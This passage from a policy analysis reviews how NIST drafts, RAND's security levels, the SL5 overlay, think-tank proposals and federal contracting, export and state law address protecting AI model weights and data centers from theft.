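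The operators also lacked a common vocabulary. Supercomputers differ so much in design and use that their owners had trouble sharing security solutions (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). SP 800-223 gave them a reference design that names the main parts and lists the threats to each. With that in place, the same group finished its overlay 27 months later.

Revision 5 of SP 800-53 is the exception, taking three years to go from draft to final text. Every civilian agency and many contractors depend on that catalog, so a small change in wording can cost a lot of people money. Part of the delay was reportedly due to a review by OMB's regulatory office, which was holding up several NIST documents at the time.

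NIST works quickly when someone powerful sets a deadline and the knowledge already exists. The AI Action Plan set no deadline for AI data-center security, and much of the knowledge about stopping foreign intelligence services is secret or untested. NIST can still build on the supercomputer documents, as the July 2026 draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) does.

### The Cyber AI Profile and the AI overlays

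NIST's two other AI security projects suggest how quickly it moves in this field without a deadline. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attackers who use AI. According to the document, NIST began with a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and ran three public working sessions in August and September. On December 16 it published a "preliminary draft", an extra step before the usual initial public draft.

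NIST counted more than 6,500 contributors, according to ClearanceJobs, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports over 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft. NIST held another workshop in January 2026 and more working sessions in the spring. D2P Magazine reported that NIST planned to release the initial public draft in 2026. In autumn 2026 the project page, by then titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Wide consultation probably improves the document, but it also gives NIST staff more comments to read.

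The AI overlays would adapt SP 800-53 to AI systems. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reported on the concept paper for them in August 2025. They are to cover several uses of AI, including chatbots and software agents, and one is for AI developers, who have the most valuable weights to protect. NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, and to address one use at a time.

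In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or sorts things into categories. The next update on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is from October 20, when NIST renamed the overlays to comply with the president's order on terminology.

The publication series NIST has chosen may also weaken the overlays. NIST (2026) planned to put the outline's content into two interagency reports, and the Cyber AI Profile is an interagency report too. SP 800-234 is a Special Publication, so Circular A-130 already requires agencies to apply it. An AI overlay in an interagency report would do much the same job for a different kind of system, but agencies would not have to apply it until OMB told them to. OMB could do that in a short memorandum.

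### One control, three organizations

SP 800-53 has a control on "media use", which covers actions such as plugging a portable drive into a server, one way to steal model weights. The control has blanks where each organization specifies which kinds of media it covers, on which systems, and whether to restrict or ban them. One part has no blanks and bans any portable drive without an identifiable owner. The control is in all three baselines.

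Suppose the Department of Agriculture runs its assistant for farmers on its own computers. FIPS 200 and Circular A-130 require the department to start from a baseline, which includes this control. It can ban all drives, or allow encrypted ones that it has issued. To weaken the control, it must record why, and a senior official must accept the risk in writing.

If the department moves the assistant to a hall that an AI company runs, the system still counts as federal and the legal duty stays with the department. OMB therefore tells agencies to set out the company's responsibilities in their agreements. The company has to control portable drives because its contract requires it. If the department's lawyers forgot to include that clause, the department has broken federal policy, but the company may not have broken any rule.

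The control is voluntary in the next hall, where the same company trains its own model, even if the racks, chips and technicians are identical. The company may well have a stricter rule of its own, or it may let engineers plug in whatever they like.

Voluntary documents may have more legal force than this suggests. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's briefing, warns that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company was careful. That is plausible, and it could apply to SP 800-53 too. But a plaintiff needs an injury to sue over. The theft of customers' bank details creates thousands of possible plaintiffs, whereas the main victim when a spy copies model weights is the company that failed to protect them, and the theft may stay secret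 for years.

A technician who works in both halls and carries a drive from one to the other poses a harder problem. The company might apply the government's rule to the whole site, because one rule is easier to teach and enforce than two. It could also apply the rule only to the government's racks and leave its own hall unchanged. FISMA and Circular A-130 apply to the federal system, not to everything its operator owns, so the company can apply the rule as narrowly as the department will accept.

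## What NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centers covers and what it leaves out

NIST published SP 800-239, its draft on AI data centers, on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. In about 20 pages, Guo and Tomlinson analyze how an AI data center differs from a scientific supercomputer and what threats it faces. They intend the draft to "lay the groundwork" for security guidelines that NIST has yet to write. It contains no controls, baseline or overlay.

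Yang Guo works in NIST's Computer Security Division and was first author on both supercomputer documents. Bennett Tomlinson works at CAISI. Starting from supercomputers saved them a lot of work because AI data centers and supercomputers both use thousands of processors that share one job over very fast connections, and NIST had finished its supercomputer overlay less than three months earlier. But a university supercomputer rarely holds a single file that a foreign government would spend years trying to steal, so the supercomputer documents are a weaker guide to protecting model weights.

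### Four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide the machinery into the same four zones that NIST used for supercomputers.

| Zone | On a scientific supercomputer | In an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Scientists and administrators log in, start jobs and move data | An *AI gateway* also takes requests from outside applications and returns the model's answers |
| Management | Administrators configure the machines and schedule jobs | The same work, with far more logging and monitoring |
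| Computing | Processors run simulations at high precision | Dense racks of AI chips train and run models at lower precision |
| Data storage | Fast file systems hold very large datasets | *Object storage* holds most of the raw data, and the system often exchanges data with outside sources |

The access zone differs the most between supercomputers and AI data centers. A supercomputer usually has a known list of users, while an AI data center may serve anyone with an account. Its gateway sends each request to a suitable server, measures each customer's usage, and filters questions and answers. Some models also look up documents in outside databases before they answer. All this traffic gives attackers more ways to get in and take data out.

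Object storage keeps each piece of data as a labeled unit, without folders. It supports only two basic operations, storing an object and fetching one, which makes it cheap and fast at very large scale. An intruder with the right credentials can steal data simply by fetching it.

The lower precision also reduces the amount of data a thief has to move, although Guo and Tomlinson discuss it only as a way to save time, memory and power. Scientific programs typically store each number in 32 or 64 bits, while AI chips increasingly use 16 or 8. A model that takes up one terabyte at 8 bits per weight would take up two at 16.

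### Threats to the machines and the models

The draft lists threats and challenges under fourteen headings. Several cover problems that are serious for operators but don't involve an attacker, so fixing them wouldn't prevent spying. Chips fail daily or even hourly in the largest data centers, and one failure can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Some defective chips pass their factory tests but later occasionally miscalculate without raising an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*.

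Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on *firmware* among the most significant real attacks. Firmware is software built into a component that runs underneath the operating system. An attacker who alters it can keep access even after a complete reinstallation of the server's software, and sometimes after the hard drive is replaced.

The *baseboard management controller* is an especially attractive target. It is a small, separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators restart the server, change its settings and update its firmware remotely. It has its own network and works independently of the main operating system. A data center with tens of thousands of servers could hardly operate without these controllers, because staff would have to go to the rack each time a machine froze. But an intruder who takes one over has most of an administrator's power over that server, and security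 software on the server may not detect the intrusion.

Operators often share each chip among several customers to keep it busy, which creates a different risk. A malicious customer could break out of its software compartment into another customer's, or find data in the chip's memory that wasn't cleared after the last job. The draft also cites 2025 research on Rowhammer attacks, in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that nearby cells change value. On AI chips, these changes can badly damage a model's accuracy.

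Renting out chips also creates what the draft calls a three-way "trust dilemma". The customer wants to keep its data private, the model's owner wants to keep the weights private, and the operator has to protect the data center from the programs they both run. A company that trains its own models in its own building avoids most of this problem.

Attackers can also tamper with equipment or software before it arrives at a data center. In December 2022 someone planted a malicious component in a test version of PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use to build models. Attackers can hide harmful changes in training data and ready-made models from the internet too.

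Insiders include employees and contractors with legitimate access. Guo and Tomlinson add AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, because these programs also work inside the system with granted permissions. This seems right, so vetting people can solve only part of the insider problem.

Training a single model across several sites adds long-distance connections that attackers can tap or interfere with. Companies train this way because one site may not have enough power, cooling or space. Microsoft, for example, connects data centers at different sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can work on the same training run.

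A thief may not need a model's weights. In a *distillation attack*, the thief sends the model a huge number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Protecting the weights doesn't stop this, and each request can look like ordinary use.

### Six groups of measures

Guo and Tomlinson group their recommendations under six headings. They want operators to strengthen the access zone by recording prompts and answers and using AI to screen the prompts for signs of an attack. They also want monitoring throughout the data center, so that staff can spot unusual use of data or models and later prove to an auditor what happened.

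The draft's third heading combines zero trust with the use of a few trusted hardware components, which sounds contradictory. *Zero trust* means that the system checks every user, device and program each time it requests something, even if it is already inside the network. A *hardware root of trust* is a component that nobody can alter, and it checks firmware and other software before they run. *Confidential computing* keeps data encrypted and isolated while a processor works on it, so even the operator's own staff cannot read it.

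The other three headings are human approval for actions with serious consequences, workflows that recover from hardware failures, and building in security and testing from the start of a project. All three are sensible, but some would help much more against theft than others. Recovering quickly from a broken chip saves money, but it may create more copies to steal, because operators regularly save a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the partly trained model, to restart from. The draft describes checkpoints as a way to recover from failures and doesn't mention that each one contains the model's weights.

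Some of the threats also have no recommendations specific to them. For example, no heading deals specifically with the connections between sites, though encryption and monitoring would presumably help there.

### One attempted theft

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants a model whose weights take up one terabyte, and it has the password of an administrator at the data center.

The access zone should stop the intruder first. Under zero trust, the system should check the device and the administrator's permissions as well as the password. But a capable service might have taken over the administrator's own laptop and could then pass these checks.

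The intruder then enters the management zone and tries to install altered firmware on some servers. A hardware root of trust should detect the change and prevent the firmware from running. The security staff should also notice an administrator contacting machines unrelated to their job, if someone has defined what normal behavior is.

The finished weights are in the data storage zone. The administrator's account should not have permission to fetch them, since someone can maintain a server without reading the files on it. The operator could also require a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights. That would fit the draft's advice on human approval, but Guo and Tomlinson apply the advice mainly to preventing the release of the wrong model by mistake, so an operator could follow their example without protecting the weights.

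If storage is too well guarded, the intruder may try the computing zone, where the weights must be in memory whenever the model is running. Confidential computing should make that memory unreadable from outside the chip, but an operator cannot add this feature to a chip that lacks it.

Finally, the intruder has to get a terabyte out of the building. That would take about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, which would give the security staff much longer to notice. The draft mentions such limits in one sentence, as an option for "some high-security AI data centers", and gives no figure.

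The intruder has to get past several zones, and each offers a chance to stop the theft. But an operator could follow every recommendation and still lose the weights, because Guo and Tomlinson don't specify how strict any measure has to be. The draft also doesn't cover bag searches or staff vetting, which would matter if the intruder recruited a technician to carry a drive out through the front door.

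### What NIST left for later

The draft covers only the "computing environment", meaning the machines and software in the four zones. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the equipment that controls power and cooling, the supply chain and the people who work there to a related project. They use "AI data center" to mean the computing environment, so a reader who skips the introduction could easily think the draft covers the whole site. They describe threats from suppliers and insiders but don't explain how to inspect a shipment or screen a job applicant.

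Dividing up such a large subject is reasonable, and NIST's Computer Security Division knows more about servers than about physical security. But a spy can choose the easiest way in, so until NIST finishes the other parts, an operator who relied on this one could spend heavily on encrypted memory and leave the loading dock unsecured.

The draft also doesn't specify which attackers the measures should stop. Guo and Tomlinson mention criminals, industrial spies and governments, but don't say which measures would work against each. The AI Action Plan asked for standards for *high-security* data centers, but NIST has so far published something closer to a general description of AI data centers and their problems.

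Because NIST chose to issue the document as a Special Publication, Circular A-130 would require federal agencies to apply the final text. That requirement would have little effect if the draft stayed as it is, because it contains little that an agency could pass or fail.

NIST does not appear to have published the comments or a revised draft by early December 2026. It may still have to release the comments, because they are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a related draft that classifies attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and asked for comments by December 18. The classification should help people use the same terms for the same attacks, but it covers models and agents and does not set requirements for data centers.

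The workshop on July 22 and 23 gives a better idea of where NIST may be heading. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies, gave the opening remarks. The agenda (NIST, 2026) includes a talk by Tomlinson on a "Security Standard Framework" for AI data centers, which suggests that CAISI is planning something broader than the July draft. The workshop also included discussion groups on facilities and supply chains, and a session on construction, power and physical security.

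In two other talks that afternoon, Lisa Thiergart described a standard for "Security Level 5" and Jair Aguirre of RAND, a research organization, described one for "SL3". Each standard is for a particular level of attacker, and both names come from a scale that RAND published two years earlier.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how to keep a leading model's weights from being stolen. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They divided attackers into five groups by resources, listed the ways each might reach the weights, and asked the experts how likely each method was to work. The list has 38 methods, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

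Each security level corresponds to one group of attackers:

- Security Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target.
- Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and many insiders.
- Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable intelligence services.
- Level 5 should plausibly stop the operations those services care about most.

The scale describes the protection a company is paying for more precisely than a phrase like "good security" does. A company that claims Level 3, for example, acknowledges that it does not expect to stop a determined foreign government.

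The levels are estimates. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some disagreed sharply. RAND also studied only theft of the weights, not sabotage or the theft of training methods, partly because weights are easier to protect than what engineers know.

### The SL5 overlay

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into something companies can build. This nonprofit project at the Institute for Security and Technology includes security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, among others, but these people don't necessarily endorse all of it.

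The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of controls. Its web edition, last updated on June 4, has 43 controls in 10 families. Anyone can write an overlay, so the task force didn't need NIST's permission, and NIST doesn't have to adopt the result.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker much more specifically than NIST does. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The customer they mainly have in mind is an AI company close to automating its own research. Such a company would earn more and more from using its best models internally, and a rival government would badly want to copy or sabotage those models.

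The design has two layers. The company's most sensitive work takes place on a network that can link several sites through encrypted lines but has no connection to the outside world. This network contains *weight enclaves*, which hold the weights and only the software needed to train, run and study the model. Each enclave must be in a single building. Programmers cannot try out code there, and every program needs testing and a cryptographic signature before it can run.

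Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave. Because model weights are large files, a low enough limit makes stealing them take impractically long, even if every other defense fails and nobody notices.

The limit works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than its weights. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a team of researchers, though perhaps not for thousands of AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by sending out only the model's conclusions, without its written reasoning. The limit is harder to apply to a public chatbot. If a million people were each receiving about 35 words a second, the building would have to send out roughly 200 megabytes a second, enough for a terabyte to leave in under an hour and a half.

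The task force does not allow publicly accessible systems on the protected network. A company could follow the overlay for its unreleased research models, but would have to protect the models it sells to the public some other way.

The physical rules come largely from those that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle highly classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that is shielded against radio signals and normally has no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. All wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

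Unlike in the government's system, the company's own chief security officer or the site's security manager certifies that the building meets the rules. That is convenient for a voluntary standard, but a regulator or customer would probably want an independent check.

The March version covers only things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. The task force wants companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It plans to base the full overlay on the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information (Impact Level 6), but it has not yet worked out how the two fit together. A company would therefore have to meet a long list of other requirements in addition to the 43 controls.

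Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can investigate its employees well enough to find a foreign agent without government help. They consider current methods for detecting poisoned training data inadequate against skilled attackers, and they are unsure whether chips with all the necessary protections will be available in time.

Thiergart and colleagues are less hopeful about confidential computing than NIST is. They point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and that chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks, which a spy with a job in the building might carry out. New security features take years to design, so a company would have to ask for them long before it ordered the chips.

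### Proposals from two think tanks

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines several of the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, to see where they fall short in a data center that one company owns and uses only for training. It finds that many of their requirements still apply, but that they were written for other kinds of computers.

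An ordinary data center concentrates its defenses on data going in and out, and can inspect much of the traffic between its own machines. The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange so much data that equipment fast enough to inspect it may not exist. Even when staff detect an intruder, they may hesitate to shut down the cluster because every lost hour of computing is expensive.

The foundation also noticed the problem with checkpoints that the July draft does not address. It recommends strict access controls wherever operators store checkpoints, and it recommends treating the network that connects management controllers as one of the most sensitive in the building. It found that standards outside classified settings rarely do enough about the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, which a nearby spy may be able to read.

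*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), focuses more on what governments should do. Drawing on 21 experts in computer and hardware security, it proposes a standard that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in stages, until data centers that meet it can stop attacks by the most capable governments. It suggests that NIST's Computer Security Division write the standard with CAISI, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NSA and industry. The authorship of the July draft fits the first part of that suggestion, but the draft only prepares for the first stage.

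IAPS also wants the government to pay for research on the attacks that companies are least ready for, such as reading secrets from a chip's power use or tampering with cables and cooling equipment before delivery. It wants companies to report break-ins and near misses. The people who write security standards can't learn much from incidents they don't hear about. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed, perhaps correctly, that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

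### Is a high baseline with additions enough?

Most of these proposals start with a standard set of strong controls and add to it. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with NIST's baseline for high-impact systems and writing an overlay for AI. The SL5 Task Force uses the same method, but with a tougher starting point and much tougher additions. This method is practical because many companies already know the catalog, auditors know how to check it, and nobody has to debate basic controls such as passwords and fire doors again.

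In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young disagree with the method itself. They conclude that taking a general-purpose data center and adding controls "has limited upside". They sketch a special-purpose design, more like a factory, with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight restrictions on what anyone can bring in.

The argument makes sense because a simpler design can remove a route for intruders that a control would only make harder to use. Staff have to monitor a network connection around the clock, and one mistake may be enough to let an intruder in, but removing the connection removes the need to monitor it. Similarly, a company that changes its software every day has to check every change, whereas a building with fixed software needs a thorough check only occasionally.

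RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes a similar approach to buildings that run finished models. It proposes strictly separated systems, mathematical proofs that important parts behave as intended, and *data diodes*, which let data through in only one direction. RAND recommends these buildings for national security and emergency response, and says operators can build them now "with proven technologies".

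That is hard to reconcile with the task force's worry that suitable chips may not arrive in time, since both aim for Level 5. The difference may partly be because they are meant to protect different activities. A building that only runs a finished model can do the same few things every day. Researchers training a new model need to change their code, try experiments and move a lot of data, so a building with fixed software would be nearly useless to them.

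A high baseline with a good AI overlay is probably enough against attackers up to Level 3, if companies follow it. It is much less likely to stop the best intelligence services. IAPS notes that foreign governments frequently break into even high-security government systems, many of which already have strong baselines. For models used in government work, a special-purpose building looks like the better choice. Nobody has shown how to give the same protection to a company still training its models, though the SL5 overlay is the most detailed attempt so far.

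The debate is weakest on cost, because none of these proposals seems to estimate the price of complying. The available figures show what is at stake. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. IAPS reports that operators were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centers. Even expensive walls might add only a small percentage to a budget of that size.

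Slower research could cost far more than the walls. Under the SL5 overlay, a company could not connect two weight enclaves directly and would have to carry any large transfer between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make training across distant sites infeasible, and have asked for evidence that long-distance encrypted lines could be safe enough to relax the rule. A company that had spent billions on connecting its sites would have a strong reason to object, especially if its competitors did not have to follow the rule.

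IAPS argues that companies are likely to spend too little on preventing theft because some of the harm falls on national security and on other firms. It also points out that security is usually cheaper to build in than to add later. An operator can improve logging in a finished data center within weeks, but might have to shut it down to shield the walls or replace the chips. This is a problem for a standard that becomes stricter in stages, because companies are building data centers now and NIST has not yet written the first stage.

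## How other bodies turn a voluntary document into a requirement

Enforcing a security requirement takes a legal duty to meet it, someone who checks compliance, and a penalty for failing. Without checks, the duty mostly binds honest people, and an inspector who can't threaten a penalty can only write a report. NIST normally provides none of the three for private firms.

Other bodies make NIST's voluntary documents mandatory, usually by naming them in a contract, a regulation or the conditions for something a company wants. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that SP 800-239, NIST's July draft on AI data centers, may enter federal contracts this way once it is final. The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a shared job for the data center's operator, its customers and the owners of the models, but puts more of the burden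 on the operator. An agency that copied the text into a contract would have to decide which of them was in breach if a model's weights leaked.

### FedRAMP

A company usually needs approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to run a cloud service for a federal agency. OMB set up the program in 2011, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FISMA requires the agency to protect its information, and FedRAMP extends that duty to the supplier through a baseline of controls from NIST's catalog, SP 800-53. The baseline has 156 controls for a low-impact service, 323 for a moderate one and 410 for a high one.

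An independent assessor, whom the company chooses and pays, tests whether the controls work. An agency official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After that, the company must scan its systems every month and bring an assessor back every year. Since 2025, GSA has been replacing some of this paperwork with automated checks.

FedRAMP can't fine a company that falls short, but it can withdraw the company's authorization, and the company then usually loses its federal customers. This threat matters only to companies that sell to agencies, and most to those that sell them a lot. The government also wants to buy new technologies quickly, and in 2024 GSA adopted a plan to speed up their approval, particularly for generative AI, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP Finalizes Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*.

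FedRAMP approves a service, so an AI company can run a copy of its model for agencies on separate, closely guarded servers without improving security where it trains the model. If the weights are the same in both places, a thief would target the training site because it is less protected.

### Defense contracts and SP 800-171

The Defense Department sets many of its contract terms through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). One DFARS clause, 252.204-7012, appears in almost all of the department's contracts, except those for ready-made commercial products. It requires contractors that keep sensitive but unclassified defense information, such as drawings of an aircraft part, on their own computers to follow SP 800-171. NIST wrote SP 800-171 for contractors, drawing on the longer SP 800-53, and the version the department uses has 110 requirements.

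The contractor must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours. If it stores the information with an outside cloud service, that service needs security equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline. The contractor must put the same clause into its subcontracts if the subcontractors will handle the information, so a machine shop that has never dealt with the Pentagon can be bound by a NIST document because its customer has a defense contract.

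For years contractors mostly assessed their own security and sent the Defense Department a score. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which took years to finalize and began appearing in contracts in November 2025, requires some of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor. A contractor that falls short can lose its contract or fail to win the next one.

But the clause protects only the government's information and lets contractors decide how to protect their own secrets. An AI company could keep the aircraft drawings on a well-guarded office network and its model weights on another network that the clause doesn't cover.

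### The False Claims Act

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes recklessly ignoring the truth. If a contract requires SP 800-171, a company that sends invoices while hiding that it hasn't followed the document may be liable, even if its systems were never breached.

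Since 2021, the Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against false statements about computer security. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, describes a steady run of settlements through 2025 with companies that had accepted security clauses without spending the time and money to comply.

In March 2025 MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million. In January 2021 it had reported a score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110, for its compliance with SP 800-171. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

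A whistleblower brought the case and received $851,000 of the settlement. The act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share, so the government can learn about violations without hiring inspectors to find them. This may be the best check on an AI company, because other engineers are the people most likely to know that engineers are copying weights onto laptops. But they can use the act only if federal money is involved, so employees of a company that never bills the government would have no false claim to sue over.

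### State laws and industry regulators

Some states limit the legal liability of companies that follow NIST guidance. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business has a defense against certain lawsuits over a data breach if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171 all qualify. Utah has a similar law, and Connecticut shields such businesses from punitive damages. Texas did the same in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

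These laws don't require anyone to follow NIST, and nobody checks whether a company does until a case reaches court. They also deal with personal information. A company that loses its customers' addresses could use the Ohio defense, but model weights aren't personal information, so the law gives a company little reason to protect its weights.

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a plan that covers several subjects, including how the company draws on national and international standards and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about half a percent of what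 Google's Gemini Ultra cost to train, according to an estimate cited by RAND.

This law imposes a duty and a penalty, but the company writes the plan. The plan could describe the SL5 overlay or something much weaker, and the company would comply either way as long as it did what it had published. The attorney general also has no standing team of inspectors to check whether it did.

Regulators of particular industries can be stricter because they already supervise the companies in them. Federal examiners inspect banks' computer security and can order a bank to improve it. When the Department of Health and Human Services sets a penalty for a hospital that broke the rules on protecting patients' data, it must consider whether the hospital had followed recognized practices, such as NIST's, for the previous 12 months. No federal agency supervises AI developers in this way. The Federal Trade Commission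 can act against a company that deceives its customers about security, but it has little basis for doing so if the company has promised little.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to attach security conditions to AI chips, which foreign data centers badly wanted and could hardly get without American permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13. The rule extended license requirements for advanced chips to most of the world and added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails", with security standards in place as other countries built it.

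The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the rule updated an existing authorization for *validated end users*, buyers whom the government has approved in advance. These buyers could get chips more easily, without applying for each license separately, if they accepted the attached security conditions.

Coalfire, a firm that assesses companies' computer security, lists the rule's main requirements. A data center had to meet SP 800-53 at FedRAMP's high baseline, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The rule singled out nine controls, including round-the-clock guards and tests in which hired intruders try to get past the entrances. The operator also had to follow NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which NSA had published as advice, and Defense Department construction criteria for rooms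 that hold highly classified intelligence.

This arrangement would have made the security requirements enforceable for an AI data center. The authorization imposed the duty, the assessor checked compliance, and a company that broke the terms risked losing its supply of chips. Willful violations of export law can also bring up to 20 years in prison. Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a law firm, observed that foreign companies were in effect volunteering to come under American jurisdiction in exchange for the most advanced AI technology. Commerce, NIST's parent department, had made NIST's catalog a condition of getting the chips without giving NIST any new powers.

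The rule deferred enforcement for 120 days and some of the data-center security requirements for a year. No company ever had to comply, because Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, that it would rescind the rule. Commerce argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

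No general rule of the same kind seems to have followed. Commerce has instead set conditions deal by deal. In November 2025 it allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements, which its announcement did not spell out. Individual deals let officials fit the terms to the buyer, but other companies can't prepare for terms they haven't seen, and outsiders can't judge them.

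### Executive Order 14141

The day after BIS published its rule, Biden offered companies a similar exchange, this time for the use of federal land. Executive Order 14141, of January 14, 2025, required the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three federal sites each and lease them to companies for very large AI data centers. Construction was to start by January 2026, with the sites fully running by the end of 2027. The companies would pay for everything and supply enough clean power to match their use.

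Applicants had to describe their security measures, including limits on who and what could enter the building. The winners also had to accept requirements for computer, supply-chain and physical security, and for evaluating the national security implications of the models they developed there. Because the two departments owned the land, they would have been well placed to check compliance, and a company that broke its terms could have lost the use of a building it had paid for.

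Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, apparently before either department had signed a lease under it. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, also offers federal land for data centers but focuses on faster permits. It has no comparable list of security conditions, though it directs the Defense Department to consider security when leasing sites on military bases. The White House released its AI Action Plan the same day, which called for a new plan to secure AI data centers.

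The departments can still write security terms into a lease, but no presidential order now requires them to. An official who wants to attract builders quickly has a reason to leave out expensive terms.

### Security in the defense authorization acts

Members of Congress attach a lot of AI policy to the annual defense authorization act because the bill nearly always becomes law. The fiscal 2026 act became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires, and then build it into DFARS and CMMC. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the framework must draw on established standards, including NIST's SP 800 series. The department could use SP 800-239 in the framework if NIST finished it in time.

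Section 1513 suits AI better than clause 252.204-7012 because it protects the model itself. It covers the weights, the source code, and the methods and data behind any AI the department acquires. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI for the department. The most capable systems are to get protections in line with those for national security systems.

If the Defense Department read the section broadly, a company that sold it a model might have to protect the weights everywhere it kept them, including in the data center where it trained the model. That would close the gap FedRAMP leaves. The department could also read the section narrowly and require protection only for the copies it uses, which would be cheaper for everyone but do much less to prevent theft.

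Congress set no deadline for the framework, asking only for a plan with milestones and a status report by June 16, 2026. It also ordered the department to weigh the benefits of each security requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that the department will put speed first. They point to a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", and they urge Congress to keep pressing for a serious analysis.

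Lawfare, a publication on national security law, is more hopeful. It describes security as one area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, since Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes using it securely. Both views could be right, because the Pentagon may sincerely want secure AI and still reject a control that would delay a model by three months.

Congress considered going further in the act for fiscal 2027. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee reported in June, has a section on prototyping secure AI data centers and another on insider-threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, covers companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department and lists the theft of model weights among its "covered incidents".

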